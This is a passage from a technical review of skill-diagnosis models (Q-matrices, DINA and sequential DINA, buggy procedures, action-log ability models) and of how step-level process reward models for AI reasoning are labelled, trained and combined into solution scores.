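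That is too few for many competition problems, but the next stage can add or remove skills. The fitting program starts by giving each entry of the reference matrix a 0.9 probability of being correct, so an entry changes only if the answers are more than nine times as likely with the change as without it. The program estimates the models' mastery profiles at the same time.

Problem I16 asks for the smallest distance, a, between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9, and wants the value of a². The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is

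x² + (½x² − 9)² = ¼[(x² − 16)² + 68].

The squared bracket can't be less than zero, and it equals zero when x² = 16. The minimum is therefore 68/4, so a² = 17.

The clustering had assigned this problem only to "Range of Functions". If the problem needed no other skill, models with that skill should do equally well whether or not they also had "Solve Equations". Suppose, using made-up figures close to the study's averages, that models with all the required skills succeed half the time and the others 15% of the time. Each wrong answer from a model that has the first skill but lacks the second then favours adding "Solve Equations" by 1.7 to 1 (0.85 against 0.5). Each right answer from such a model counts against adding it by 3.3 to 1. Five wrong answers and no right ones would be enough to overcome the nine-to-one prior against adding it. The program did add "Solve Equations", which Liu and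 colleagues attribute to the need to solve (x² − 16)² = 0.

The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues found it after seeing the result, and another of their examples is less convincing. In problem I582, two quadratic equations with real coefficients a and b share a root, and the solver must find every possible value of a + b. The program replaced a skill involving complex numbers with "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". Liu and colleagues defend this change by arguing that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two answers, a + b = 2, arises only when the shared root isn't real, so a solver who ignored complex roots would miss it.

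Both revisions add "Solve Equations", and another possible explanation is that this column has come to separate generally strong models from weak ones. The column was named after its original cluster of problems, before the program began adding others based on the models' answers. If so, adding the skill would improve the fit for many problems, whether or not they involve equations.

The slip rates are also worrying, because models that supposedly had every skill listed for a problem still got it wrong about half the time, on average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the benchmark, on which average accuracy was only 26%, but required skills missing from the list would also raise the slip rates.

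The method works well in simulations. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 500 examinees and slip and guess rates of 0.3, it recovered 99.8% of the Q-matrix entries under the 0.9 prior and 95.5% under a weaker prior of 0.6. With 3,000 examinees, it recovered practically all entries under either prior. But the simulated answers followed DINA and had lower slip rates than the MATH data. The errors in the simulated reference matrix were also random, whereas clustering by text makes systematic errors because it starts by giving every problem one skill.

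The method has also been mathematically proven to find the right Q-matrix as the data grow, but the proof assumes that every possible profile occurs among the examinees. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, so 2,765 models can't include them all.

### Checking the skills a language model names

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to name the skills directly. They requested two to four specific skills for each of 9,523 items from five benchmarks and forbade labels like "problem solving" that would fit almost anything. This produced 13,276 different phrases, which they converted to embeddings and merged by similarity into 100 clusters. Each cluster became a column of the Q-matrix, which marks an item as requiring a skill if at least one of the item's phrases fell into that cluster.

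The researchers chose 100 clusters as a compromise between readable profiles and predictive performance. They tried seven sizes from 50 to 500 clusters, and predictive performance on new items hardly changed. Good prediction therefore gives little reason to believe there are 100 skills rather than 50 or 500. Merging phrases into clusters also discarded detail. Items had an average of 2.9 phrases but only 1.5 skills after merging, and 36% of the clusters contained fewer than ten items.

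This Q-matrix is not revised based on the answers, so its quality depends on the labels. Three annotators with master's degrees in engineering judged 780 item-skill pairs, at most ten per skill. By majority vote, they accepted 652 (83.6%). Their agreement was reasonably good, with an average kappa of 0.715. Because large and small clusters contributed similar numbers of pairs, the acceptance rate over the whole matrix could differ.

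Arda and colleagues asked the annotators only whether each assigned skill was necessary, not whether the item needed any others. The 83.6% therefore reflects only whether the listed skills belonged there. An item that needed four skills but listed only one would pass if that one was necessary. In DINA terms, the check could catch superfluous skills, which inflate guess rates, but not missing skills, which inflate slip rates.

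They also tested whether seeing a solution changes the labels. For 2,470 mathematics and science items, they compared labels written from the question alone with labels written from the question and a reference solution. They measured overlap as the number of words shared by both sets of labels, divided by the number of distinct words across the two sets. The overlap was 0.73 between two runs without the solution, but only 0.37 between labels written with and without it.

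Some of that drop could be a change of wording, since different phrases can still end up in the same cluster. A second language model, which wasn't told which labels came from which condition, showed no overall preference: among the 357 items on which it made a consistent choice, it chose the labels written with the solution 49.6% of the time. It chose the question-only labels more often in mathematics and the solution-based ones more often in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It is therefore unclear which labels are better, but the skills the labeller lists for an item can change a good deal when it is also given a solution.

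### Q-matrices from written reasoning

If seeing a solution matters this much, a language model could solve the item and record the skills it uses. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) tested this with four models and 11 of Tatsuoka's fraction problems. The models solved each problem step by step and labelled the steps with four skills: subtracting fractions, simplifying, separating the whole number and borrowing. A skill went into the Q-matrix if at least one step carried its label. For comparison, the same models also filled in the whole Q-matrix without solving the problems.

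Q-matrices built from the solution steps agreed with an expert Q-matrix on 80.9% of entries, compared with 87.7% when the models filled in the matrix directly, based on majority results over 100 runs. Only GPT-4o mini did better with the steps. The step-based matrices were also less stable, with 41% of entries changing at least once over repeated runs, compared with 25% for the direct ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Kim (2026) in which regenerating a Q-matrix with the same model and settings changed many examinees' mastery profiles, even after majority voting.

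However, a stable matrix isn't necessarily correct. At its two lower randomness settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same direct Q-matrix in all 100 runs, and that matrix differed from the experts' on four of the 44 entries.

The advantage of the step-based method is that a researcher can look up why an entry is there or missing. Zhang and colleagues examined one setting for each model more closely and found 32 disagreements with the expert matrix, 29 of them omissions. Sometimes a model had performed the operation inside a step that it labelled as something else. In other cases the instructions were too narrow, or the experts had assigned a skill to a whole type of problem although the numbers in a particular problem didn't require it.

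Experts can disagree about which skills a problem requires. For 3 7/8 − 2, the expert matrix in this study lists fraction subtraction, but the eight-skill Q-matrix doesn't, and the solver only has to subtract 2 from 3. For two other problems, statistical checks on 536 students' answers suggested removing the simplifying skill, which the models had often omitted too. A language model can therefore be right to omit a skill that experts listed.

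A good fit to students' answers also doesn't establish which skills each task requires. One step-based matrix, from DeepSeek v4 Flash, fitted the answers about as well as the expert matrix under DINA. But when Zhang and colleagues used the more general G-DINA model to compare the resulting profiles, only 64% of the students received the same profile from both matrices.

### More than one way to solve a problem

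Much of this trouble comes from assuming that each item has one correct list of skills. To solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student can borrow to get 3 16/12 − 2 7/12, or convert both numbers to get 52/12 − 31/12. Both methods give 1 3/4 but require different skills. The table gives a simplified, constructed Q-matrix for the item.

| Method | Convert to improper fraction | Borrow | Subtract fractions | Simplify |
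|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Converting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the Q-matrix contained only the first row, a student who converted would appear to be guessing. Borrowing would act like a superfluous entry, and the item's guess rate would rise as more students converted.

De la Torre and Douglas's extension of DINA keeps both rows. It computes an ideal response for each method and uses the higher one, so a student who has every skill for either method counts as prepared. The item has a single slip rate and a single guess rate, so the model treats both methods as equally reliable.

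*Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies* develops a more general model that also accounts for how examinees choose between methods. In a constructed example, a student would succeed 90% of the time by converting and 30% of the time by borrowing. If the student always picks the better method, the chance of success is 90%. If the student instead picks each method in proportion to how well it works, converting three times out of four, the chance falls to 75%. The model also covers students who favour the better method more strongly than this but don't always choose it.

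An ordinary Q-matrix lists two skills in the same way whether a task requires both or either one is enough. Arda and colleagues give an example of each. On a problem about people trading books, AI models with both listed skills succeeded 74% of the time, and those with only one succeeded 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which they had. On an instruction-following task, the listed skills were keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, slightly more often than models with both.

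For AI examinees, the labeller may also have assumed a method that the model didn't use. Liu and colleagues took their initial skills from reference solutions, and Arda and colleagues took theirs from the questions. Neither group used the models' own working. In problem I16, a model could substitute u for x², which turns the squared distance into ¼u² − 8u + 81. The standard formula for the minimum of a quadratic then gives 81 − 64 = 17, with no equation to solve. A model could also try many values of x numerically.

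In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the four models ten variations of one borrowing problem. GPT-4o mini always tried to subtract first and borrowed only when the result was negative, while the other three borrowed at the start. Both methods require the same skills, so this difference doesn't affect the Q-matrix, but the Q-matrix is wrong when a model uses a method that requires different skills, such as converting instead of borrowing.

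A developer could write a separate Q-matrix for each AI model based on the steps the model writes out, if those steps reflect how it reached its answer. But the same wrong answer would then count against different skills in different models, which would make their profiles hard to compare. The developer could avoid this by collecting the methods that many models use and giving each method its own row, though this would make the Q-matrix larger.

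Even that would not cover a model that remembers the answer from its training data and uses none of the listed skills. The row for this case would contain only zeros. Every examinee meets those requirements, so the ideal response would be 1 for all of them and the item would provide no evidence about anyone's skills. The analyst has to leave that row out and treat remembered answers as guesses.

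## How educational testing grades the steps of a solution

The models described so far use only whether each answer is right or wrong. Other psychometric models also use the student's working. The simplest of these are suited to problems whose steps come in a fixed order.

### Scoring a step only if the earlier ones succeeded

Gerhard Tutz proposed the *sequential model* in 1990. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³. The solver takes the root to get 7, subtracts 9 to get −2, and cubes −2 to get −8. The score is the number of steps completed before the first failure, so it runs from 0 to 3. A student who finds the root but then writes 7 − 9 = 2 gets a score of 1, whatever comes next.

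Each step has its own difficulty, which matters only for students who get that far:

P(score of at least r, given a score of at least r − 1) = F(θ − δᵣ)

Here θ is the student's ability, δᵣ is the difficulty of step r, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A later step can be easier than an earlier one. Tutz points out that 7 − 9 is easier than √49, but the student has to find the root before subtracting.

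This model has a single ability for all the steps, so it can't identify a missing skill. In 2016 Wenchao Ma and Jimmy de la Torre published a version that uses a mastery profile instead. Their *sequential DINA model* gives each step its own row of the Q-matrix and its own slip and guess rates. Lin and Xu (2023), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models*, explain that a row lists the skills a student needs for that step once the earlier steps are right. A constructed Q-matrix for Tutz's problem would be:

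| Step | Take a root | Subtract below zero | Cube a negative number |
|---|---|---|---|
| √49 = 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 − 9 = −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−2)³ = −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A student who reaches a step completes it with probability 1 − s if they have every skill listed in the step's row, and with probability g otherwise. To find the probability of a given score, we multiply the probabilities of completing each step up to that score by the probability of failing the next one.

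Suppose a student lacks only the last skill, and every step has s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. The student's chances of completing the three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.16 |

The most likely score is 2, which indicates the missing skill. The final answer alone would be wrong 84% of the time, the same rate as for a student who lacked only the first skill or only the second.

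The next table shows what we could conclude about a student from this one problem if we knew nothing about them beforehand. We assume that the student has each skill with probability 0.5 and that the skills are unrelated.

| What the marker records | Has root skill | Has subtraction skill | Has cubing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer only | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Score 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
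| Score 1 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Score 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Score 3, or right final answer only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A wrong final answer counts slightly against all three skills, while a step score of 2 counts heavily against one and in favour of the other two. When the answer is right, the step score adds no information, because in the model only a student who completes every step gets the right answer. Step scores are therefore most useful on problems that students often get wrong.

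A score of 0 provides no evidence about a student's subtraction or cubing, because the student never reached those steps. To measure those skills, a test needs other items that don't require taking a root first.

Fitting the model doesn't need special software. R Documentation's *sequential.items* describes a function that turns each step into a separate yes-or-no item, or "hurdle", which an ordinary diagnosis program can analyse. This assumes that the steps of a solution are locally independent. A student who is tired or has misread the question may make mistakes on several steps in a row, which would break that assumption.

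Under the sequential rule, Student A, who went wrong at the second step but then added correctly, scores 1 out of 4. Some labels for AI reasoning likewise stop at the first error. The sequential rule is simple to apply, but it discards the evidence that A can add. Giving credit for the addition would keep that evidence, but the score would no longer count the steps before the first failure, so the sequential model would not apply.

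### What partial credit means

Many tests give points for partly correct work without assuming that students complete the steps in order. A common model for such scores is the *partial credit model*, which Masters promoted in 1982. It describes the odds that a student who scores either r − 1 or r gets the higher score.

These odds compare two adjacent scores, and they can differ greatly from the odds of completing step r. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) notes that talk of "steps" has caused misinterpretation. The student in the worked example takes the root successfully nine times out of ten, so the odds of completing the first step are 9 to 1. But the student scores 1 with probability 0.09 and 0 with probability 0.10, so the odds in the partial credit model are only 0.9 to 1. They are low because a student who gets past the root usually gets past the subtraction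 too, and so rarely stops at 1. Reading these odds as the difficulty of the step would wrongly suggest that the student has trouble with roots.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when the model's thresholds, one for each extra point, are out of order. Andrich regards this as an anomaly, while Adams and colleagues do not. Tutz argues that the partial credit model doesn't require the thresholds to be in order. Another standard choice, the *graded response model*, describes the chance of reaching at least a given score, and it doesn't isolate the difficulty of a single step either.

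To draw conclusions about steps, a test designer needs a marking rule and a model that both follow the order of the steps. A mark of 2 out of 3 can't support those conclusions if one marker gives it for two correct lines and another gives it for a good attempt with a small mistake.

### Errors in the marks and in the Q-matrix

The sequential DINA model does not account for a marker's mistakes separately, so they are included in the slip and guess rates. Suppose a marker in the worked example misjudges one step in twenty at random. A student with the required skill would then get credit for the step 86% of the time instead of 90%, and a student without it 23% of the time instead of 20%.

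That is a small change for one step, but the effect grows with the length of the solution because one correct step marked wrong stops the scoring. With the same error rate, a flawless ten-step solution would get full marks only 60% of the time. Random errors at least resemble ordinary noise, but if a marker always rejected a valid but unusual method, students who used it would appear to lack a skill, and testing them on more items of the same kind would make the wrong diagnosis look more certain.

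Scoring each step also requires more rows in the Q-matrix. A test of 30 three-step problems has 90 rows, any of which could be wrong. Ma (2020), in *Evaluating the Fit of Sequential G-DINA Model Using Limited-Information Measures*, simulated such tests with five skills, changed 5% of the Q-matrix entries and recorded how often a statistical test of fit detected the changes. The results below are for 1,000 examinees. The lower figure in each range is for items with more steps.

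| Slip and guess rates | Simulations in which the test noticed the errors |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 83% to 95% |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 38% to 71% |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 9% to 21% |

Some researchers instead accept a model if the standardized root mean square residual, a summary of its errors, is below 0.05. With the noisiest items, the wrong Q-matrices averaged about 0.03, so they would have passed. Ma concludes that no single cut-off works. Fit tests would probably help even less with data like the language models' answers to MATH, where the average slip rate was about one half.

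### Mistakes as faulty procedures

A step score shows where a solution failed but not what the student wrote there. Suppose two students reach −2 correctly. One cubes it to get 8 because they always drop the minus sign, and the other gets −6 because they multiply by three. Both score 2, and the sequential DINA model gives them the same profile, although each would need a different explanation from a teacher.

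In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a computer program they had built to diagnose such differences in subtraction. It treats a systematic mistake as a *bug*, a small change to the correct procedure that a student follows consistently. Tatsuoka recalls that people had thought only humans could do this kind of diagnosis. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain that a claim about a bug must predict both which problems the student will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug as real only if it could produce a student's answers to an entire test. By then, BUGGY and its successor had analysed several thousand students' tests, and few new bugs were turning up.

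BUGGY's approach differs from modeling errors as missing skills plus noise because it uses the wrong answer itself as evidence. The correct answer to 408 − 384 is 24. A student who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column gets 124, and one who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 184. DINA scores both answers as wrong, which suggests that both students probably can't borrow. BUGGY's approach distinguishes the two errors and predicts each student's next answer.

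The choice of numbers still matters, as it did in Tatsuoka's borrowing example. Both students would answer 561 − 526 with 45 instead of 35. A marker would have to look at the working to see that one calculated 11 − 6 and the other 6 − 1.

Treating errors as fixed procedures also has a weakness, because students don't always stick to one bug. Brown and VanLehn explain bugs by supposing that a student has learned an incomplete procedure and gets stuck, for example when they have to borrow from a zero. The student then improvises a way to continue, called a *repair*, and might try different repairs on different days. VanLehn called this "bug migration" in a 1990 passage that the reference page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* reproduces.

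On this view, the two accounts are similar, because the stable part of the problem is a missing piece of the procedure, which is much like a missing skill. The repair determines which wrong answer the student gives, so knowing it helps a teacher explain a particular mistake but may not help the teacher predict the next one. The number of bugs is also a practical difficulty, because someone has to describe each one before a program can recognize it. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that the original studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs even in ordinary subtraction.

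Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, revived this approach on a larger scale. Using 67 education papers, they turned 101 documented misconceptions, or "malrules", into short programs. The programs work on 498 types of problem, from bare calculations to word problems, and produce both a correct solution and the one a student following the malrule would give.

Chen and colleagues used the library to test whether language models could recognize a student's faulty procedure from one example and predict that student's next answer. In one case, a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 because they treat the root of a sum as the sum of the roots. The next problem asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct answer is about 8.54, but the student would answer 11 by repeating the mistake.

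The table shows the average accuracy of nine language models.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the student's answer to the same type of problem, from a wrong answer | 56.1% |
| The same, with the student's steps | 64.6% |
| Predict the student's answer to a different type of problem, from a wrong answer | 40.5% |
| The same, with the student's steps | 46.5% |
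| Apply a malrule from a written description | 32.3% |

Seeing the steps improved predictions on different types of problem for eight of the nine models. Qwen3-4B did worse, falling from 39.1% to 34.6%. Steps can help partly because a single wrong answer may fit more than one malrule. For example, two malrules both give the answer 45 for 561 − 526, a subtraction from the library.

The accuracy figures will date quickly because the nine models had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, and none was close to the strongest models of late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that the students were programs that never slipped or changed their repairs. Real students would be harder to predict, and one worked mistake might not be enough to show whether a student was following a consistent rule.

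### Measuring ability from a log of actions

Neither step scores nor lists of bugs work well for tasks that examinees can work through in many orders. In a computer simulation or a puzzle, one person may reach the goal in ten actions, while another may explore for a while first. The computer records every action, but there is no agreed list of steps to score.

The *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, which Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, published in May, measures how consistently a person chooses good actions. It gives every available action a value that depends on the reward the action brings now and the rewards it makes possible later. The probability that person j chooses action a in situation s is

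P(a | s, βⱼ) = exp(βⱼ A(s, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(βⱼ A(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the average action in that situation, on a scale common to the whole task. β is the person's ability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they pick the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.2, the person with β = 3 picks the better action 65% of the time.

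The values come from a function, such as a neural network, that all examinees share. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each person's ability and adjusting the function. The function has to fit people's choices while roughly obeying the rule that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. LaMar's earlier model, published in 2018, required recalculating a full table of values for every ability level considered, which becomes impractical for large tasks.

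Xu and Ji first tested their model on peg solitaire, a puzzle in which the player removes pegs by jumping other pegs over them. They simulated 200 players with known abilities and compared their results with LaMar's published ones. On the board with the most possible positions in that comparison, 5,923, the typical error in estimating the logarithm of ability was 0.10, compared with 0.40 for LaMar's model, and the calculation took 19 seconds instead of 371. The new model could also handle a board with more than 23 million positions, although the error there was 0.45.

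They then applied it to real logs from AQUALAB, an educational game about marine science. Estimated ability averaged 1.18 in sessions where the player completed nothing, 1.51 where they finished some tasks, and 2.34 where they finished a whole job. Estimated ability also correlated with total reward (0.58), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the rewards had helped determine the values from which the model estimated ability. The researchers had also kept only 8,474 of 106,315 recorded actions, mostly those that changed the reward noticeably.

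To find decisive actions, Xu and Ji calculate how much a person's estimated ability would change if one action counted slightly more. With two available actions whose values differ by Δ, and a probability p of choosing the better one, an action's contribution is in proportion to

- β(1 − p)Δ if the person chose the better action
- −βpΔ if the person chose the worse one

For the person with β = 3 and a difference of 1, the better choice contributes 0.14 and the worse one −2.86. The model already gives the better choice a high probability, so observing it adds little, while an obvious mistake has a large effect.

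On one solitaire board, the largest contributions came from mistakes that low-ability players made in moves 3 to 8. This matched the structure of the puzzle, where the number of ways to finish successfully started to fall sharply around move 3, and by move 8 the position was usually either solvable or lost. In general, though, the calculation identifies the actions that most affect the ability estimate, which aren't necessarily the ones that decided whether the person succeeded.

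The method also produces only one number per person. It can identify the move at which a player went wrong, but not which skill the player lacked. Xu and Ji add that in open-ended tasks the estimates depend on how researchers define the situations, actions and rewards.

### When the actions add something to the answer

In *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions*, Park, Hwangbo and colleagues (2026) examined which actions carry information beyond a person's overall ability. They used logs covering 1,996 people in the United States and 14 items from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which people solve everyday problems with simulated email, web pages and spreadsheets.

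Park and colleagues added the actions to an item response model that already accounted for ability and difficulty, because simply comparing people who succeeded with people who failed would pick out anything that able people tend to do. They represented each action by a number that also reflected its timing and what the person had done before, since opening a folder can be exploration at the start of a task and checking at the end. The fitting method shrank an action's estimated effect towards zero unless there was good evidence for it.

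Of 2,025 combinations of an action and an item, 126 (6.2%) were clearly associated with success or failure. On an item that asked people to sort replies to a party invitation, 16 actions had such an association. For example, moving the relevant emails into the right folders was associated with success, and dragging unrelated emails with failure.

On another item, people had to count the blues CDs in a spreadsheet and select the total from a menu. Selecting the correct total had by far the strongest association with success of the three actions, but that action is the same as giving the right answer. Sorting the spreadsheet by genre was also associated with success, which suggests an organized approach, though the researchers treat that interpretation as tentative.

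They classified the 14 items by where the informative actions occurred. In five items, most of these actions were final choices like this one. In another five, they were spread over the intermediate steps, and the other four items had both kinds. A detailed log therefore doesn't always add much information beyond the answer, and a test designer has to check each item to see whether it does.

Even a clear association between an action and success doesn't show that the action helped, because people who already understood the task may have been more likely to take it. Some actions are also hard to interpret. On an item about returning a lamp, clicking one link was associated with failure, but the researchers couldn't tell from the log what the link did.

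## How step-level reward models label and score AI reasoning

The psychometric models in the last section start from steps that someone has already marked. Developers train language models on far more solutions than people could mark, so they train a step-level reward model to do the marking. To build one, they split solutions into steps, label some of them as right or wrong, train the model on those labels and choose a way to combine its step scores into one score for the whole solution.

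Researchers usually split a solution into steps by its layout. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at the blank lines. A step might therefore contain one calculation or several, whereas in sequential DINA a test designer chooses the steps.

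### Labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of step feedback and final-answer feedback, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their annotators compared each AI solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

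Uesato and colleagues' best system gave a wrong final answer 12.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best earlier system. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a wrong step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. This system used a reward model trained on final answers, but the version trained on human step labels did about equally well, at 12.9% and 3.8%. Both started from a language model trained to imitate human-written solutions, which is itself a kind of step feedback. Oddly, the predictions of the reward models trained on final answers matched the human step labels more closely than the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues thought this might be specific to GSM8K.

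They had human labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and published them as PRM800K. Annotators nearly always stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

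The resulting reward model, used to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions, picked a right answer for 78.2% of a sample of 500 MATH problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, labeled by the large reward model. The model trained on step feedback again picked right answers more often than the one trained on final answers.

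These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. By January 2025, Zhang and colleagues got 87.1% on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model just by taking the most common of eight answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent reasoning systems as combining large-scale pretraining, more computation at answering time and reinforcement learning, often with rewards from automatic checks. These checks don't require a step-level reward model.

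### Labels from completion rates

Human labels are expensive, so many developers compute labels from final answers instead. They cut a solution off after a given step and have a language model finish it several times. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls this model the "completer". If K continuations produce c right answers, there are two common labels, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines as follows:

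- soft label = c/K
- hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step, so a ten-step solution needed 80. A binary search needs fewer. The developer tests the middle of the solution, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half should contain the first error. This finds the error among 16 steps in four tests, provided that continuations never succeed again once they have started to fail.

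Step labels can be wrong because a completer can recover from a mistake. Suppose a language model writes Student A's false line, which turned 5/2 into 5/4. One continuation may add 5/4 + 18/4 and get the wrong answer. Another may correct the error by starting again and get 7, which counts in favour of the false line.

In a constructed example, we sample eight continuations from a step and label the step good if any of them succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the wrong step is labeled good with probability 0.94. If the completer recovers only 5% of the time, that probability falls to 0.34.

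We can describe these label errors as slips and guesses. A guess is a wrong step that passes, and a slip is a correct step that fails because all eight continuations go wrong later. The table shows both for three constructed completers.

| Completer | Success after correct step | Success after wrong step | Slip rate of label | Guess rate of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles with the problem | 10% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
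| Usually finishes, rarely recovers | 60% | 2% | under 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Usually finishes, often recovers | 80% | 30% | under 0.01 | 0.94 |

The labels differ across rows even though the steps are the same, so a completion-rate label depends on both the correctness of the step and the ability of the model completing it. The most capable completer here gives the least useful labels because it passes almost every step. Sampling more continuations makes the hard label more lenient. If a model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step passes with probability 0.96 when we sample 64 continuations.

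With a stricter rule requiring four successes out of eight, the strongest completer would pass only 19% of wrong steps and still pass 99% of correct ones, but the weakest would reject more than 99% of correct steps. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one-eighth to seven-eighths on three million training examples. Performance fell as the threshold rose, perhaps because too many correct steps in their data came from problems that the completer could rarely finish. They recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

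They also explain why completion rates are an awkward target. The rate estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which AI researchers call a *value*, but whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on what happens afterwards.

*SCAN* (2025) treats the errors in these labels as noise and tries to reduce their influence on training. But errors from recovery are partly systematic. If a completer reliably corrects a certain kind of mistake, the labels will keep marking steps with that mistake as correct, and collecting more labels won't help.

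### Labels from a judge

Developers can also ask a language model to read the solution and judge each step directly, which avoids sampling continuations. However, the model can miss some kinds of errors, and Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPRM* that the model's labels can depend on the wording of the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the completion rates agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of their data. A reward model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion-rate labels. This makes sense if the two methods tend to fail on different steps, since the filter can't remove a mistake that both miss.

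### Training the reward model

The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a score r between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. For a step with label y, the usual training loss is the *cross-entropy*:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all labelled steps. For a wrong step (y = 0), a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.22, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

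The same formula works with soft labels, as in *From Static to Dynamic* (2025). The loss is then smallest when the score equals the completion rate. For the wrong step from which the completer recovers 30% of the time, a perfectly trained reward model would output 0.3 if trained on soft labels and 0.94 if trained on hard ones. Both scores differ from the probability that the step is correct, which is zero.

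When labels stop at the first error, we can also write the objective in terms of where that error is. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use this form:

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Training maximizes the logarithm of this probability at the true position of the first error, which is equivalent to minimizing the summed cross-entropy loss up to that step. For example, if a three-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.10, at step 2 with probability 0.63 and at step 3 with probability 0.11. The remaining 0.16 is the probability that there is no error.

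Some reward models write an explanation before they give a label. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for questions that require looking up documents, where a step can be logically sound but unsupported by the passage it relies on. Other models add a second label. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, checks biological protocols and also labels the type of error.

### From step scores to a choice of answer

To compare whole solutions, developers need one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Another option is to take the lowest step score. The two methods can rank solutions differently. For example, a solution with five scores of 0.9 has a product of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.9, so it ranks below a solution with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.7 and 0.99 by product (0.68) but above it by minimum (0.7). Multiplying also penalizes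 long solutions, because every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product.

Neither rule suits completion rates. A solution to a hard problem might have rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, since the completer often fails until only the answer is left to write down. The product is then 0.125, even though the solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for reward models trained on completion rates, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. But using only the last score removes most of the difference between a step-level model and an outcome model.

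*Best-of-N* means picking the highest-scoring of N finished solutions. In *beam search*, the program keeps the few highest-scoring unfinished solutions, generates several next steps for each, and repeats the selection.

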